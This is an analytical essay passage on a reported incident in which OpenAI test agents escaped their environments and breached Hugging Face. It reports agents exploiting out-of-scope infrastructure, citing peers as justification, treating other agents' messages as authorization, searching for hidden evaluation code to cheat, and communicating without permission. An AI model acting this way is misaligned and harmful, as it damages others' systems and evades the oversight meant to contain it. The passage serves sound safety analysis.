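There is a good case that the incident shows poor safeguards more than a wrong goal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI dates the first observations to late May. It had not applied its public products' protections to these tests, and it estimates its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. When OpenAI used ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software in a later evaluation, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

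Such a large drop is strong evidence that the set-up matters, but it does not remove the need for containment. If 5% of agents attempted a break-in without the standard instructions and 0.05% did with them, a run of 20,000 agents would still produce about ten attempts. The drop also does not explain why the model behaves better. It may be following clearer instructions, or it may have learned to behave differently in settings that resemble ordinary use.

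Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation, because the later investigation found that many agents recognized the attack as out of scope. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Before that investigation, Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that the models did not know they were hacking and were just completing a task. The original instructions permitted agents to exploit only the specified flaw, but these instructions were less help once agents began receiving requests from one another, and some agents treated another agent's message as authorization. OpenAI also acknowledges that its agents had no safe way to stop when a task was impossible.

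Weak containment explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why they tried. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. However, an alignment failure is not necessarily goal misgeneralization, which requires a correct training reward. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and evaluation code had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced them. To the extent that training rewarded cheating, the reward was misspecified, and the agents were repeating in the test what had worked before.

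The unauthorized communication fits goal misgeneralization somewhat better. OpenAI had trained its models to work together on shared tasks with an approved tool, and it believes they extended this habit to tasks they were supposed to do alone. But the communication became more common during training, so the reward may also have encouraged it.

OpenAI's planned remedies address several of these explanations. The company is strengthening its sandboxes and monitoring, rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken, and training them to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. If the combined measures work, we still won't know which explanation was right.

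Researchers could learn more by repeating the test in a sealed simulation and truthfully telling the agents that any correct flag will pass, however they obtained it. Agents whose only goal was a passing score would submit their flags and stop. If agents kept trying to break into other systems, they would be pursuing something else, such as access or the success of the group. The model most responsible for the incident may never be tested this way, because OpenAI has quarantined its weights. At the time of the investigation, even the company's own researchers could not query it.
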